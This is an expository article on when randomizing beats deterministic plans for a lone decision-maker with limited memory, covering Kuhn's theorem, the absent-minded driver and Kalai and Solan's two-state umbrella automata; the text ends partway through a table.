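# Kalai and Solan on when randomization beats deterministic plans under bounded memory

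## Why randomizing seemed useless to a lone decision-maker, and the exception (1953 to 1997)

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when the results are uncertain. One of its older questions is whether a person with no opponent to outwit can ever gain by choosing at random. The standard answer is no, but the short argument for it rests on an assumption about memory that game theorists began to examine in the 1950s. In *Randomization and Simplification*, a working paper of 2000, the game theorists Kalai and Solan showed that a person whose plan has only two memory states can do strictly better by randomizing, even in fully predictable surroundings that the person's choices do not affect.

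### The case against the coin

Randomizing is useful against an opponent who could exploit a pattern. A rock-paper-scissors player, for example, can avoid having a pattern by picking each move with probability one third. A decision-maker with no opponent seems to have no such reason to randomize. The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1987 that it is hard to accept that "serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin". The philosopher Icard quotes this remark in *Why Be Random?* (2019) as a summary of the traditional view.

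Icard takes an example from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and puts numbers to it. A driver approaches a stop sign at an empty crossing, and there is a 0.1 probability that a patrol officer is watching. The driver loses 20 units if ticketed and 1.1 units by stopping, in time and brake wear. Running the sign therefore loses 0.1 × 20 = 2 units on average, so the driver should stop. Flipping a fair coin to decide loses (2 + 1.1)/2 = 1.55 on average. Biasing the coin can change the average loss to anything between 1.1 and 2, but can't bring it below the 1.1 lost by always stopping.

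The general argument is the same sum with more terms. Suppose a person has n complete plans with expected payoffs V₁, …, Vₙ, and draws plan i with probability rᵢ. The draw is worth

r₁V₁ + r₂V₂ + … + rₙVₙ,

which is a weighted average of the Vs, and a weighted average never exceeds the largest number in it. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so a lottery over plans is worth no more than the best plan in the lottery. When two plans tie for best, a coin can choose between them at no cost, but also at no gain. Icard adds a condition: the state of the world must not depend on how the person makes the choice. An opponent who learns a player's probabilities before moving violates that condition, which is one reason games are different.

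The weighted-average argument covers only lotteries over complete plans. It would not apply if someone who randomized partway through could behave in a way that no such lottery reproduces. Whether this is possible depends on what the person remembers.

### Information sets, recall and Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists draw a decision problem as a tree. At each branching point, either the decision-maker or chance moves, and each path from the root to a tip is one possible sequence of events. An information set is a group of decision points that the decision-maker cannot tell apart, so any plan must prescribe the same thing at all of them. A deterministic plan, or pure strategy, names one action for each information set.

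A decision-maker can randomize in two ways. With a mixed strategy, they draw one complete deterministic plan at random before anything happens. With a behavioral strategy, they make a new random choice each time they reach an information set.

A person has perfect recall if, at every decision point, they remember everything they previously knew and did. Harold Kuhn introduced the idea in 1953. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, quote his explanation that the rules allow each player to "remember everything she knew at previous moves and all of her choices". Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, test for perfect recall by listing, for each decision point, the information sets the person has passed through and the actions they took there. The person has perfect recall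 if any two points in the same information set have the same list. Otherwise, they have imperfect recall, which means they once knew something and later forget it.

Kuhn proved that perfect recall is necessary and sufficient for every mixed strategy to have an equivalent behavioral strategy, meaning one that reaches each point of the game tree with the same probability. Most textbooks prove only that it is sufficient, but Foo and Schipper point out that Kuhn proved both.

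Mixed and behavioral strategies can give different results when a player forgets her own moves. Suppose a woman puts her key in the left or right drawer at night, forgets which by morning, and has time to open only one. With a mixed strategy, she tosses a coin beforehand to choose between two complete plans, "left, then left" and "right, then right". She always finds the key, and each drawer comes up half the time. No behavioral strategy, which randomizes separately at night and in the morning, can achieve both. If both drawers are possible each time, she will sometimes hide the key on the left and look on the right. But the mixed strategy works only if she remembers in the morning which plan the coin picked, and that is more memory than the problem allows. For this reason, Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, treat behavioral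 strategies as the natural ones for forgetful players.

For the lone decision-maker, the converse matters more. With perfect recall, lotteries over complete plans can copy every behavioral strategy. The person can make all the tosses in advance, one for each information set, and write down the results. The written list is a deterministic plan, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the separate tosses. Following the list gives every outcome the same chance as tossing on the spot. The expected payoff of a behavioral strategy is therefore a weighted average of the expected payoffs of deterministic plans, so it cannot exceed that of the best plan.

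### Why forgetting alone is not enough

Tossing in advance works even without perfect recall, as long as no run of events passes through the same information set twice, so that one toss per information set is enough. Piccione and Rubinstein called the form of imperfect recall that breaks this condition absentmindedness. The woman with the key is forgetful but not absentminded in this sense, since she can always tell night from morning and faces each decision once.

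The mathematician John Isbell had already found in 1957 that whether randomizing can help depends on absentmindedness. Piccione and Rubinstein prove the result in two parts. Without absentmindedness, for any behavioral strategy some deterministic plan does at least as well. With absentmindedness, one can choose payoffs for the same tree so that some behavioral strategy does strictly better than every deterministic plan.

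The key makes the proof of the first part easy to follow. Suppose, for illustration, that finding it in the right drawer is worth 2 (the left one sticks), finding it in the left drawer is worth 1, and not finding it is worth 0. She hides it on the right with probability a and looks on the right with probability b. Her expected payoff is

2ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

With b fixed, the payoff is a straight line in a, with slope 3b − 1. A straight line over an interval is highest at one of the ends, so she loses nothing by replacing a with whichever of 0 or 1 gives the higher payoff. Doing the same with b leaves a deterministic plan, and the best one here is "right, then right", worth 2. Piccione and Rubinstein's proof generalizes this argument. Without absentmindedness, the payoff is linear in the probabilities at any one information set when the rest of the plan stays fixed, so one can go through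 the information sets in turn and put all the probability on a single best action at each.

Forgetting can still do harm. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a person learns the outcome of a chance event and can either stop at once or go on to a later decision, by which time they have forgotten the outcome. The best plan is still deterministic. The person stops after one outcome and goes on after the other, so if they reach the later decision, they can infer the outcome they forgot. Randomizing whether to stop would only make that inference less certain.

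*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) traces any loss that a lone, optimally playing person suffers from imperfect recall to two sources, absentmindedness and moves of chance. The key problem has neither, so the woman loses nothing by forgetting, since she can settle on "right, then right" and stick to it. When the loss comes from a forgotten chance event and there is no absentmindedness, Isbell's result implies that flipping a coin cannot recover any of it.

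The second part of the proof starts from absentmindedness, which means that some run of events passes through one information set twice, with a different action each time. The payoffs are set to 1 for that run and 0 for every other. A deterministic plan prescribes the same action on both visits, so it can never produce the run, and its expected payoff is 0. A behavioral strategy that gives every action some probability sometimes produces the run, so its expected payoff is greater than 0.

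Absentmindedness makes it possible to gain from randomizing, but whether there is a gain depends on the payoffs. Piccione and Rubinstein give an absentminded problem with payoff a²b + 3a(1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the probabilities of going left at its two information sets. The highest payoff is 1, which the deterministic plan a = b = 1 achieves.

### The absent-minded driver

The payoffs in Piccione and Rubinstein's main example are much less contrived, and they do make randomizing worthwhile. A man sits in a bar late at night planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he cannot go back and spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). He knows while planning that the two intersections will look the same to him and that, when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already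 passed another.

Both intersections belong to one information set, so the driver has only two deterministic plans. "Exit" takes him off at the first exit, for a payoff of 0. "Continue" takes him to the motel, for a payoff of 1. To get home, he must continue once and then exit, which neither plan can prescribe. Tossing a coin in the bar to choose between the plans does not help, because he then gets 0 or 1 with equal chances, an average of ½.

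If he instead tosses the coin at each intersection, he leaves at the first exit with probability ½, takes the second exit and gets home with probability ¼, and continues past both with probability ¼. His average payoff is ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25, which already beats the best deterministic plan.

A fair coin is not the best coin. If p is the chance of continuing at an intersection, he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so the plan is worth

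p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, and the value there is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

| Plan | First exit (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One fair toss in the bar | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fair toss at each intersection | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Continue with probability 2/3 at each | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |

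The driver's payoff has a squared term because the same probability applies on both visits to one information set. The payoff is therefore a curve, which can peak at a probability strictly between 0 and 1. In the problem of the key, a and b multiplied each other but neither was squared, so the payoff was a straight line in each. Zheng and colleagues use the driver as a single-player example of how the payoff of a behavioral strategy is always a polynomial in its probabilities.

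Whether randomizing helps depends on the payoffs. If home were worth c instead of 4, the expected payoff would be p² + cp(1 − p). For any c up to 2, the driver should continue every time and take the motel. Above 2, randomizing is better, and the best probability of continuing is p = c/(2(c − 1)). But randomizing is a poor substitute for memory. With home worth 4, a driver who could remember passing the first exit would get 4, three times the best expected payoff from randomizing.

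Icard gives a less dramatic example, in which the driver from the stop sign case now meets 35 stop signs. The chance of a patrol officer is still 0.1 at each, but wear on the car compounds, so K stops cost a total of 1.1 to the power K. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and run three, in any order, at an expected cost of about 27.1, but the driver has to keep count to follow it. For a driver with no memory of earlier signs, always stopping costs about 28.1 and never stopping costs at least 70. Running each sign with probability 0.1 costs about 27.4 on average, which is roughly two thirds of the saving that counting would achieve over always stopping.

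The absent-minded driver became famous for a different reason. He plans to continue, but when he reaches an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be either one and calculates that exiting is now worth 2, although he has learned nothing he did not expect. The best randomized plan runs into a similar difficulty. Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency, because a driver at one intersection controls only what he does there and must take his behavior at the other as given, so exiting with probability 1/3 remains optimal. In a survey of the replies, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) found that most supported 1/3, described a rival reading that leads to 5/9, and remained undecided. The dispute does not affect which plan to adopt in the bar, and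 from here on the value of a plan means its value at that planning stage.

### Plans with a fixed number of memory states

The driver's choice at one intersection determines whether he faces another. Kalai and Solan objected that one therefore cannot tell whether randomizing affects his payoff directly or by changing the situation he faces next. A cleaner test of whether randomizing helps a lone decision-maker requires a noninteractive environment, in which the decision-maker's choices affect neither later observations nor later events. It also requires a way to limit memory that does not depend on a story about a forgetful driver.

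Restricting a decision-maker to finite automata limits its memory. A finite automaton is a plan with a fixed number of memory states, an action selection rule that specifies what to do in each state, and a behavior modification rule that picks the next state from the current state and the latest observation. Each change of state is called a transition.

A gatekeeper at a park where one coin buys one entry can follow a plan with two states, "shut" and "open", holding the gate shut in the first and open in the second. The gatekeeper observes two kinds of event, a coin dropping into the box and a visitor pushing the gate. In "shut", a coin moves the plan to "open" and a push changes nothing. In "open", a push lets the visitor through and moves the plan back to "shut", and another coin changes nothing. The plan is a deterministic automaton because every action and transition is fixed.

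The gatekeeper remembers only the current state. "Open" after one coin is the same state as "open" after five, so a visitor who overpays still gets only one entry. The gatekeeper therefore has imperfect recall, and it is also absentminded because it returns to the same two states all day.

If the park raises the price to two coins, a deterministic gatekeeper needs a third state, "shut, one coin paid". A randomized automaton is a finite automaton that may choose its actions or transitions at random, afresh at each use. A gatekeeper of this kind needs only two states, because it can open the gate with probability ½ after each coin. Visitors then pay two coins per entry on average, although some pay only one and a few pay five or six.

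## The umbrella problem: Kalai and Solan's examples (2000)

Tossing a coin lets the gatekeeper use one fewer memory state, but opening the gate changes what visitors can do next, so the park is an interactive environment. Kalai and Solan remove this complication with the example of a mayor who cannot affect the weather and decides each morning whether to take an umbrella.

### The mayor's plan

Each day is either rainy or sunny, and the weather follows a fixed cycle. The mayor decides whether to take an umbrella before he sees the day's weather. He earns 1 if he takes one on a rainy day or goes without one on a sunny day, and 0 otherwise. The value of a plan is its long-run average payoff per day, which equals the share of days on which he chooses correctly.

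The mayor must follow a finite automaton with two states, and he observes the weather each day. If both states prescribed the same action, he would do the same thing every day, so any plan that varies his action needs an "umbrella" state and a "no umbrella" state. He then has four transitions to choose, since in each state he can stay or move after rain and after sun. He can leave any of these choices to chance. He could also randomize the action itself, but Kalai and Solan prove that this never gains him anything in a noninteractive environment.

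Kalai and Solan's general framework allows the weather to be a Markov chain, in which the current weather determines the probabilities of what comes next. In the examples, though, they make the weather fully predictable to rule out uncertainty about it as the reason the mayor randomizes. He knows the whole cycle when he picks his plan. His only difficulty is that two memory states may be too few to track where he is in the cycle.

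Kalai and Solan suggest that the mayor might impose the two-state limit on himself to save mental effort, or that an able manager might write a simple rule for a subordinate who can't handle a complicated one. Banovetz and Oprea (2022), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, distinguish the difficulty of finding the best procedure from the burden of carrying it out. This helps explain why someone who can calculate the best probabilities might still choose a rule too simple to count a few days. The manager can do the calculation once, while the subordinate has to follow the rule every morning, and the two-state limit applies only to the subordinate's work. Kalai and Solan ask only what the best simple rule is and leave aside how anyone would find it.

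### Long seasons

In the first example, winter has 197 consecutive rainy days and summer has 168 sunny ones. A mayor who counted the days would always be right, but an automaton needs 365 states to count them. With two states, the mayor can take the umbrella after a rainy day and leave it at home after a sunny one. He is then wrong only on the first day of each season, so his average payoff is 363/365, or about 0.995.

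Both mistakes happen because the change of season takes him by surprise. He might hope to do better by occasionally leaving the umbrella at home even though it rained yesterday. Let p be the probability that he moves from "umbrella" to "no umbrella" after rain, and q the probability that he moves from "no umbrella" to "umbrella" after sun. Number the days of the year from 1 to 365, starting with winter. Kalai and Solan pair all the days except day 196 and work out the smallest possible chance of a mistake in each pair.

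| Pairs of days | Number of pairs | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Last day of summer and first day of winter (365, 1) | 1 | at least 1 − q |
| Two winter days (2, 3), (4, 5), …, (194, 195) | 97 | at least p |
| Last day of winter and first day of summer (197, 198) | 1 | at least 1 − p |
| Two summer days (199, 200), …, (363, 364) | 83 | at least q |

If the mayor has no umbrella on the first of a pair of winter days, he has already made a mistake. If he has one, he is right that day, but with probability p he then moves to "no umbrella" and gets wet on the second day. Either way, the chance of a mistake is at least p. The same reasoning applies to the last day of winter and the first of summer, except that the mistake is now staying in "umbrella", so the chance is at least 1 − p. The two rows involving q work the same way.

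The expected number of mistakes in a year is therefore at least

(1 − q) + 97p + (1 − p) + 83q = 2 + 96p + 82q.

This is more than 2 unless p and q are both zero. Even p = 0.01 would add almost one mistake a year, because a random move can help the mayor on only one day of the winter and can hurt him on all the others. When p and q are zero, if he is in "umbrella" and sees sun, it must be the first day of summer, so he should move for certain. If he is in "no umbrella" and sees rain, it must be the first day of winter, so he should also move for certain. The best two-state automaton is therefore the deterministic rule he started with.

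### Short seasons

Now suppose that the weather repeats every three days: rain, rain, sun. The rule that was nearly perfect for long seasons is right only one day in three here. The mayor leaves the umbrella at home on the first rainy day, because the day before was sunny, and takes it on the sunny day, because the day before was rainy.

No deterministic two-state automaton earns more than 2/3. If the mayor begins a cycle in "no umbrella", he is wrong on the first day. If he begins in "umbrella", he is right on the first day, but if he then switches states after rain, he has no umbrella on the second rainy day. If he stays in "umbrella" instead, he also stays after the second rainy day, because the state and the observation are the same, and he carries the umbrella in the sun. He therefore makes at least one mistake per cycle under any deterministic plan. If he always takes the umbrella,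 he makes exactly one and earns 2/3.

A randomized automaton has four probabilities to set, and Kalai and Solan reduce them to one. The mayor's average payoff over a three-day cycle depends on whether he begins it in "umbrella" or "no umbrella". If he begins in "no umbrella", it can't exceed 2/3, because he is wrong on the first day. His overall payoff is a weighted average of the two cases, so a plan that beats 2/3 must earn more than 2/3 in the cycles he begins in "umbrella". The transitions after sun come at the end of a cycle, so they affect only the state in which the next one begins. He should therefore always go to "umbrella" after a sunny day.

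Since every cycle now begins in "umbrella", the mayor can be in "no umbrella" when it rains only on the second rainy day. The next day will be sunny, so he should stay in "no umbrella". The only remaining unknown is p, the probability of moving from "umbrella" to "no umbrella" after rain.

On the first rainy day, he is always right. On the second, he is right if he stayed in "umbrella", which has probability 1 − p. On the sunny day, he is wrong only if he stayed in "umbrella" after both rainy days, which has probability (1 − p)², so he is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². Adding the three and dividing by the length of the cycle gives an average payoff of

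(2 + p − p²)/3.

The slope of p − p² is 1 − 2p, which is zero at p = 1/2. The payoff there is (2 + 1/4)/3 = 3/4.

| Plan | Right on first rainy day | Right on second rainy day | Right on sunny day | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what suited yesterday | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Always take the umbrella (p = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Move after rain with probability 1/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 7/16 | 35/48 |
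| Move after rain with probability 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Always move after rain (p = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Three states, deterministic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mayor does better than 2/3 with any p strictly between 0 and 1, because p − p² is then positive. With the best p, he chooses correctly on about 274 days in a 365-day year, compared with about 243 if he always takes the umbrella.

With a third state, he would never be wrong. He would go to a first "umbrella" state after sun, to a second "umbrella" state after one day of rain, and to "no umbrella" after a second day of rain. The third state raises the best deterministic payoff from 2/3 to 1, a gain of 1/3. Randomizing with two states gains 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12, a quarter as much. For the absent-minded driver, the same fraction is only a ninth.

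### One more rainy day

If the cycle is rain, rain, rain, sun, a mayor who always takes the umbrella earns 3/4. Kalai and Solan report that no randomized two-state automaton does better, but they omit the calculations, which they call tedious.

The plan from the three-day cycle shows what goes wrong. Suppose again that the mayor goes to "umbrella" after sun, and that once he has moved to "no umbrella" he stays there until the next sunny day. Let q now be the probability that he stays in "umbrella" after rain, so q = 1 − p. He is right on the three rainy days with probabilities 1, q and q², and on the sunny day with probability 1 − q³. His average payoff is

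(2 + q + q² − q³)/4.

The slope of the numerator is 1 + 2q − 3q² = (1 − q)(1 + 3q), which is positive for every q below 1. The payoff therefore rises until q = 1, where he always takes the umbrella and earns 3/4. Compared with always taking the umbrella, moving after the first rainy day loses him one correct choice, moving after the second makes no difference, and moving after the third gains him one. He can move after the third rainy day only if he stayed put after the first two, so he is always more likely to move after the first than after the third.

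A short calculation covers the remaining two-state plans. Let the mayor also return from "no umbrella" to "umbrella" after rain with some probability r, and let a be the probability that he has his umbrella on the third rainy day. If he begins the cycle in "umbrella", he is right on the three rainy days with probabilities 1, 1 − p and a. He is right on the sunny day with probability ap + (1 − a)(1 − r). The sum simplifies to

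3 − (p + r)(1 − a),

which can't exceed 3. If he begins the cycle in "no umbrella", he is wrong on the first day, so he again gets at most three days right out of four.

But randomizing does help in the same weather if the mayor has three states, which is still one too few to get every day right. A deterministic plan still earns at most 3/4, because he can't count three rainy days with two "umbrella" states. If he randomizes, he can take the umbrella for certain on the first two rainy days and toss a coin only after that. If he moves to "no umbrella" after the second or third rainy day with probability p and stays there until sun, his payoff is (3 + p − p²)/4, which reaches 13/16 at p = 1/2. The coin is useful again because the extra state prevents him from moving to "no umbrella" too early.

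### Kalai and Solan's open questions

The examples led Kalai and Solan to ask more generally when the best automaton with a given number of states is a randomized one, how well it can perform, and how far the best randomized automaton can outperform the best deterministic one. On the last question, Hellman and Cover (1971) had already shown in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that the saving in memory can be arbitrarily large for a different task, choosing between hypotheses.

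In *Complexity Constraints in Two-Armed Bandit Problems* (2004), Börgers and Morales took up the first question for a gambler with two slot machines. Each machine pays the same amount every time, and the gambler initially thinks that 0, 1 and some known amount x in between are equally likely. Unlike the mayor, he observes only the payoff of the machine he plays, so his choices affect what he learns. If he gets x from the first machine and is patient enough, he should try the second and come back if it pays 0. But with only two states, one for each machine, he can't tell on his return that he has already tried the other. If he always switches after x, he will keep going back to a second machine that pays 0, and if he never does, he may miss one that pays 1.

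The best two-state plan is to move on with some probability. If x is 1/2 and the gambler values a payoff in the next round at 96% of the same payoff now, that probability is about 0.21. In a companion paper, Börgers and Morales found that the best two-state automaton is deterministic for two machines whose random payoffs are perfectly negatively correlated, so, as with the mayor, a small change in the problem can determine whether randomizing helps.

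Kalai and Solan also asked whether randomizing is still worthwhile if it has a cost. Their calculations, like those of Börgers and Morales, treat it as free. That may be reasonable if the mayor can randomize in his head, but less so if he needs a device. In the three-day cycle, a mayor with a fair coin tosses it after the first rainy day, and half the time he tosses it again after the second. He averages 1.5 tosses per cycle and gains a quarter of a correct choice, so the coin is worth using only if each toss costs him less than a sixth of the value of a correct choice.

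### Is the number of states a good measure of simplicity?

The examples compare plans with the same number of states, so they matter only if that number reflects how simple a plan is. Kalai and Solan admit that there is no agreed measure of simplicity. They reject the option of modeling the mayor's plan, by analogy with the weather, as a small Markov chain that changes state regardless of the weather. They consider this artificial because the mayor sees the weather, and they show how much it would distort the comparison.

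In the town with long seasons, a plan that ignores the weather and has fewer than 365 states is right on at most 219 days a year. Because 365 = 5 × 73 and both factors are prime, such a plan can stay in step with the year only by repeating every 5 or 73 days, or a multiple of one of these. Repeating every 5 days is no better than always taking the umbrella, which is right on 197 days. Repeating every 73 days is slightly better. Each day of the 73-day pattern falls on five days of the year, at most three of which have the same weather, so the plan is right on at most 3 × 73 = 219 days. The mayor can achieve this by taking the umbrella for 51 days, leaving it at home for 22, and starting again. By contrast, the two-state automaton that responds to the weather is right on 363 days. It would still make only two mistakes a year if every fourth year were a leap year, while a plan that ignored the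 weather would need many more states to follow the calendar.

There is experimental evidence that people find plans with more states harder to follow. Banovetz and Oprea gave subjects a simplified version of the slot machine problem, in which the best plan needs four states, or three if the player always starts with the same machine. When subjects had to keep track of past choices and payoffs themselves, fewer than half played optimally in the typical task, and many used plans with fewer states. When a computer kept track for them, up to 90% played optimally.

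Another doubt is that automata make some easy tasks look hard. An automaton needs 365 states to count to 365, but a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, can do it easily. Kalai and Solan reply that automata only ever overstate how complicated a plan is, so a plan that needs only two states should count as simple by most measures.

This is a good defense of calling the mayor's randomized plan simple, but it does not show that the perfect three-state plan is much more complex. Oprea (2020) provides some evidence on that in *What Makes a Rule Complex?* He had 275 subjects carry out 14 rules for typing letters in response to random events, then measured how much money they would give up to avoid each rule in future. An extra state added about 24 cents to the cost on average, and an extra transition added about half as much. But a four-state rule that only required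 counting to three cost $1.23, while another rule with the same number of states and transitions cost $1.73. That 50-cent difference is about what Oprea would expect from removing two states.

The mayor's three-state plan for short seasons is a counting rule of the same kind. He takes the umbrella until it has rained twice, then leaves it at home, and starts again after sun. If he finds counting to two as easy as Oprea's subjects seem to have found counting to three, the third state may take very little extra effort, and he would do better to count than to toss a coin.

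## Why randomization helps, and which part of the plan needs it (2000 to 2003)

### Three paths through a short season

When the weather repeats rain, rain, sun, a mayor with two memory states and a fair coin is right on three days out of four. A deterministic plan with two memory states is right on at most two days out of three. Kalai and Solan explain the difference by listing everything that can happen in one cycle.

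Let A be the "umbrella" state and B the "no umbrella" state. The mayor begins each cycle in A. After the first rainy day, he stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. If he is still in A after the second rainy day, he again stays or moves with equal probability. If he is in B, he stays there. The cycle can therefore take only three paths.

| Path | Probability | Days he gets right | Payoff | Deterministic plan that follows this path | States it needs |
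|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 1/4 | Both rainy days | 2/3 | Always take the umbrella | 1 |
| ABB | 1/2 | First rainy day and sunny day | 2/3 | Take it after sun, leave it after rain | 2 |
| AAB | 1/4 | All three | 1 | Count the rainy days | 3 |

The average is ¼ × 2/3 + ½ × 2/3 + ¼ × 1 = 3/4. The first two paths each yield 2/3, which a deterministic two-state automaton could also earn, so the whole gain comes from AAB, which yields 1/3 more and occurs a quarter of the time.

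To follow AAB, the mayor must stay in A after the first rainy day and leave it after the second. A deterministic two-state automaton can't do both, but a mayor who tosses a coin will sometimes do both by chance. Kalai and Solan describe this advantage as flexibility.

The paths also show why a fair coin is best here. If the mayor moves with probability p, path AAB has probability (1 − p)p. The other two paths both earn 2/3, so he does best by making AAB as likely as possible, which means setting p = 1/2.

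### Why one toss at the outset is not enough

Suppose the mayor instead tosses his coin once, before the first cycle, to choose between always taking the umbrella and taking it only after sun. He earns 2/3 whichever way the coin lands. By the weighted-average argument, no other lottery over deterministic two-state automata does better.

The case against randomizing fails at the next step, which replaces tosses on the spot with a list of tosses made in advance, as in Kuhn's theorem. For one cycle, the mayor's list would need two entries, one for each rainy day. "Stay, stay" gives AAA, "stay, move" gives AAB, and any list that begins with "move" gives ABB. These lists have the right probabilities, and their average payoff is again 3/4. But to follow "stay, move", he has to know which entry he has reached, and that takes a third memory state. Kalai and Solan say that Kuhn's method splits the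 best randomized automaton into two plans with two states and one with three, and the mayor is not allowed to use the three-state plan.

So the randomized automaton does worse than the best plan in the equivalent lottery, earning 3/4 rather than 1. If the mayor could follow that plan, he would do so in every cycle and would not need a coin.

### The same situation twice

Kalai and Solan attribute the failure of Kuhn's conclusion to imperfect recall, because an automaton's current state does not show how the automaton reached it. Imperfect recall can't be the full explanation, since by Isbell's result a forgetful person gains from randomizing only if they are also absentminded. Kalai and Solan do not make this argument, but their example fits it if the choice of the next memory state is treated as the mayor's decision.

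When the mayor is in A and has just seen rain, his plan gives him no way to know whether it was the first rainy day or the second. On the paths AAA and AAB, he faces this situation on both days, so a single run passes through the same information set twice, which is absentmindedness. The path he wants, AAB, requires a different choice on each visit. Piccione and Rubinstein used this kind of run to prove that randomizing can help. The payoff has a squared term for the same reason as the absent-minded driver's: the chance of staying in A twice is (1 − p)².

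Absentmindedness also helps explain why only one of the four transitions is random. Under the best plan, the mayor meets "state B, rain observed" at most once in a cycle, and he sees sun only once before starting again in A. He never needs to respond differently the second time, so he can make the other three transitions deterministic. Börgers and Morales explicitly make this connection for their gambler with two slot machines, whom they call absent-minded in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense.

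### Why the action can stay fixed

The mayor tosses a coin to decide which state to move to. Once he is in a state, he doesn't need another toss to decide about the umbrella. Kalai and Solan base a general result on this distinction in *Randomization and simplification in dynamic decision-making* (2003), the published version of their work. They divide a plan into an action selection rule and a behavior modification rule, and find that in a noninteractive environment only the behavior modification rule may need randomization.

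The working paper gives a short proof. Take any automaton, however much it randomizes, and pick one of its states. Let r be the long-run share of rainy days among the days the mayor spends in that state, and let x be the probability that he takes the umbrella there. On those days, his average payoff is

xr + (1 − x)(1 − r).

If the mayor changes only x, he visits every state as often as before and meets the same weather in it, because the umbrella does not affect the weather and the transitions depend only on the current state and the weather. The share r and his payoffs in the other states stay the same, so his payoff is a straight line in x with slope 2r − 1. He should always take the umbrella if r is above 1/2 and never take it if r is below 1/2. If r is exactly 1/2, the choice makes no difference. He can repeat this for each state until he has a fixed action in all of them, without lowering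 his payoff.

In the short-season example, the best randomized automaton gives these averages per cycle:

| State | Rainy days | Sunny days | Share of rain (r) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 1.5 | 0.25 | 6/7 | Take it |
| No umbrella | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2/5 | Leave it |

It often rains while the mayor is in "no umbrella", but sun is still more common. If he tossed a fair coin in that state to decide whether to take an umbrella, he would be right on 0.625 of the 1.25 days he spends there, instead of 0.75, and his overall average would fall from 3/4 to 17/24.

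The proof also works with more actions or more kinds of weather. In each state, the mayor calculates each action's average payoff, given the mix of weather he meets there, and picks the action with the highest. Kalai and Solan add that payoffs may change over time, as long as they don't depend on earlier decisions.

The same reasoning does not apply to transitions, because changing a transition changes the mix of weather in each state. If the mayor never moves after rain, 2/3 of his days in "umbrella" are rainy. If he moves with probability 1/2, 6/7 of them are, and if he always moves, all of them are. His payoff is therefore a nonlinear function of p, the probability that he moves after rain, and it can be highest when p is strictly between 0 and 1.

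### What counts as noninteractive

The 2000 abstract calls the environments "separable", meaning that the decision-maker's choices do not affect future payoff functions. The 2003 abstract calls them "noninteractive" and requires that the choices also not affect the decision-maker's signals. The proof needs this second condition. If the gambler of Börgers and Morales changed his action in one state, he would change what he observes and therefore his later transitions, so the mix of situations in each state would change too.

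An environment can still be noninteractive when a person sees only their own payoff. In *Learning in Hidden Markov Models with Bounded Memory*, Monte and Said (2010) study a person who tries to match a hidden condition, such as high or low demand, that flips with probability α in each period. The right action succeeds with probability γ > 1/2, and the wrong one with probability 1 − γ. The person observes only success or failure. A success after betting on high demand gives the same information as a failure after betting on low demand, so the person learns the same thing from either bet. Monte and Said therefore classify the problem as noninteractive and consider only deterministic action selection rules.

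Monte and Said then find that the transitions need no randomization either, at least among two-state plans that treat high and low demand symmetrically. If α is at least γ(1 − γ), a person who acts only on the latest signal does as well as one with unlimited memory. With γ = 0.8, this holds when demand flips with probability 0.16 or more. When demand is steadier than that, more memory would help, but the best symmetric two-state plan is still deterministic. Monte and Said present this as an answer, for their class of environments, to the question of when the best automaton is a randomized one, which Kalai and Solan repeated in the published article. The general theorem shows only where randomization may be needed, and in this case it is not needed even when the memory limit binds.

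### How the mayor differs from the absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein specify what their driver forgets, so he can't tell the two intersections apart whatever plan he adopts. The mayor has a limited number of memory states but chooses what to use them for. Kalai and Solan point out this difference, and Börgers and Morales describe the search for the best two-state automaton as asking how to use a very small memory optimally. If the driver had two memory states and could choose their transitions, he could use one for "continue" and the other for "exit", and he would get home every time without randomizing. The mayor gains by randomizing even after he has found the best deterministic use of his two states.

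The proof about fixed actions fails for the driver because his choice affects which intersections he meets, whereas the mayor's umbrella doesn't affect the weather he meets. If the driver continues with probability p, over many trips he meets p second intersections for every first one. If he always exits, he meets only first intersections, where he would do better to continue. If he always continues, half the intersections he meets are second ones, where exiting would take him home. In both cases, the other action would be better for the mix of intersections he meets.

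The driver therefore has to randomize his action. In automaton terms, he has a single memory state on the road, so he has no transition to randomize. The mayor's past choices still matter to him, but only through his own memory, because today's transition determines his memory state tomorrow.

### Random starts, random actions and random transitions

Kalai and Solan ask which parts of a plan must be random for the best payoff. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, ask a related question about what finite automata can do. They distinguish randomness in the initial memory state, in the actions and in the transitions. An automaton in which only the initial state is random is a lottery over finitely many deterministic automata, like the mayor's single toss at the outset. Random actions belong to the action selection rule, and random transitions to the behavior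 modification rule.

Main and Randour count one class of automata as at least as powerful as another if it can copy every plan in the other class. A copy must give each possible course of events the same probability as the original does. It may use more states, but only finitely many.

| Random parts | Power |
|---|---|
| None | Weakest of all |
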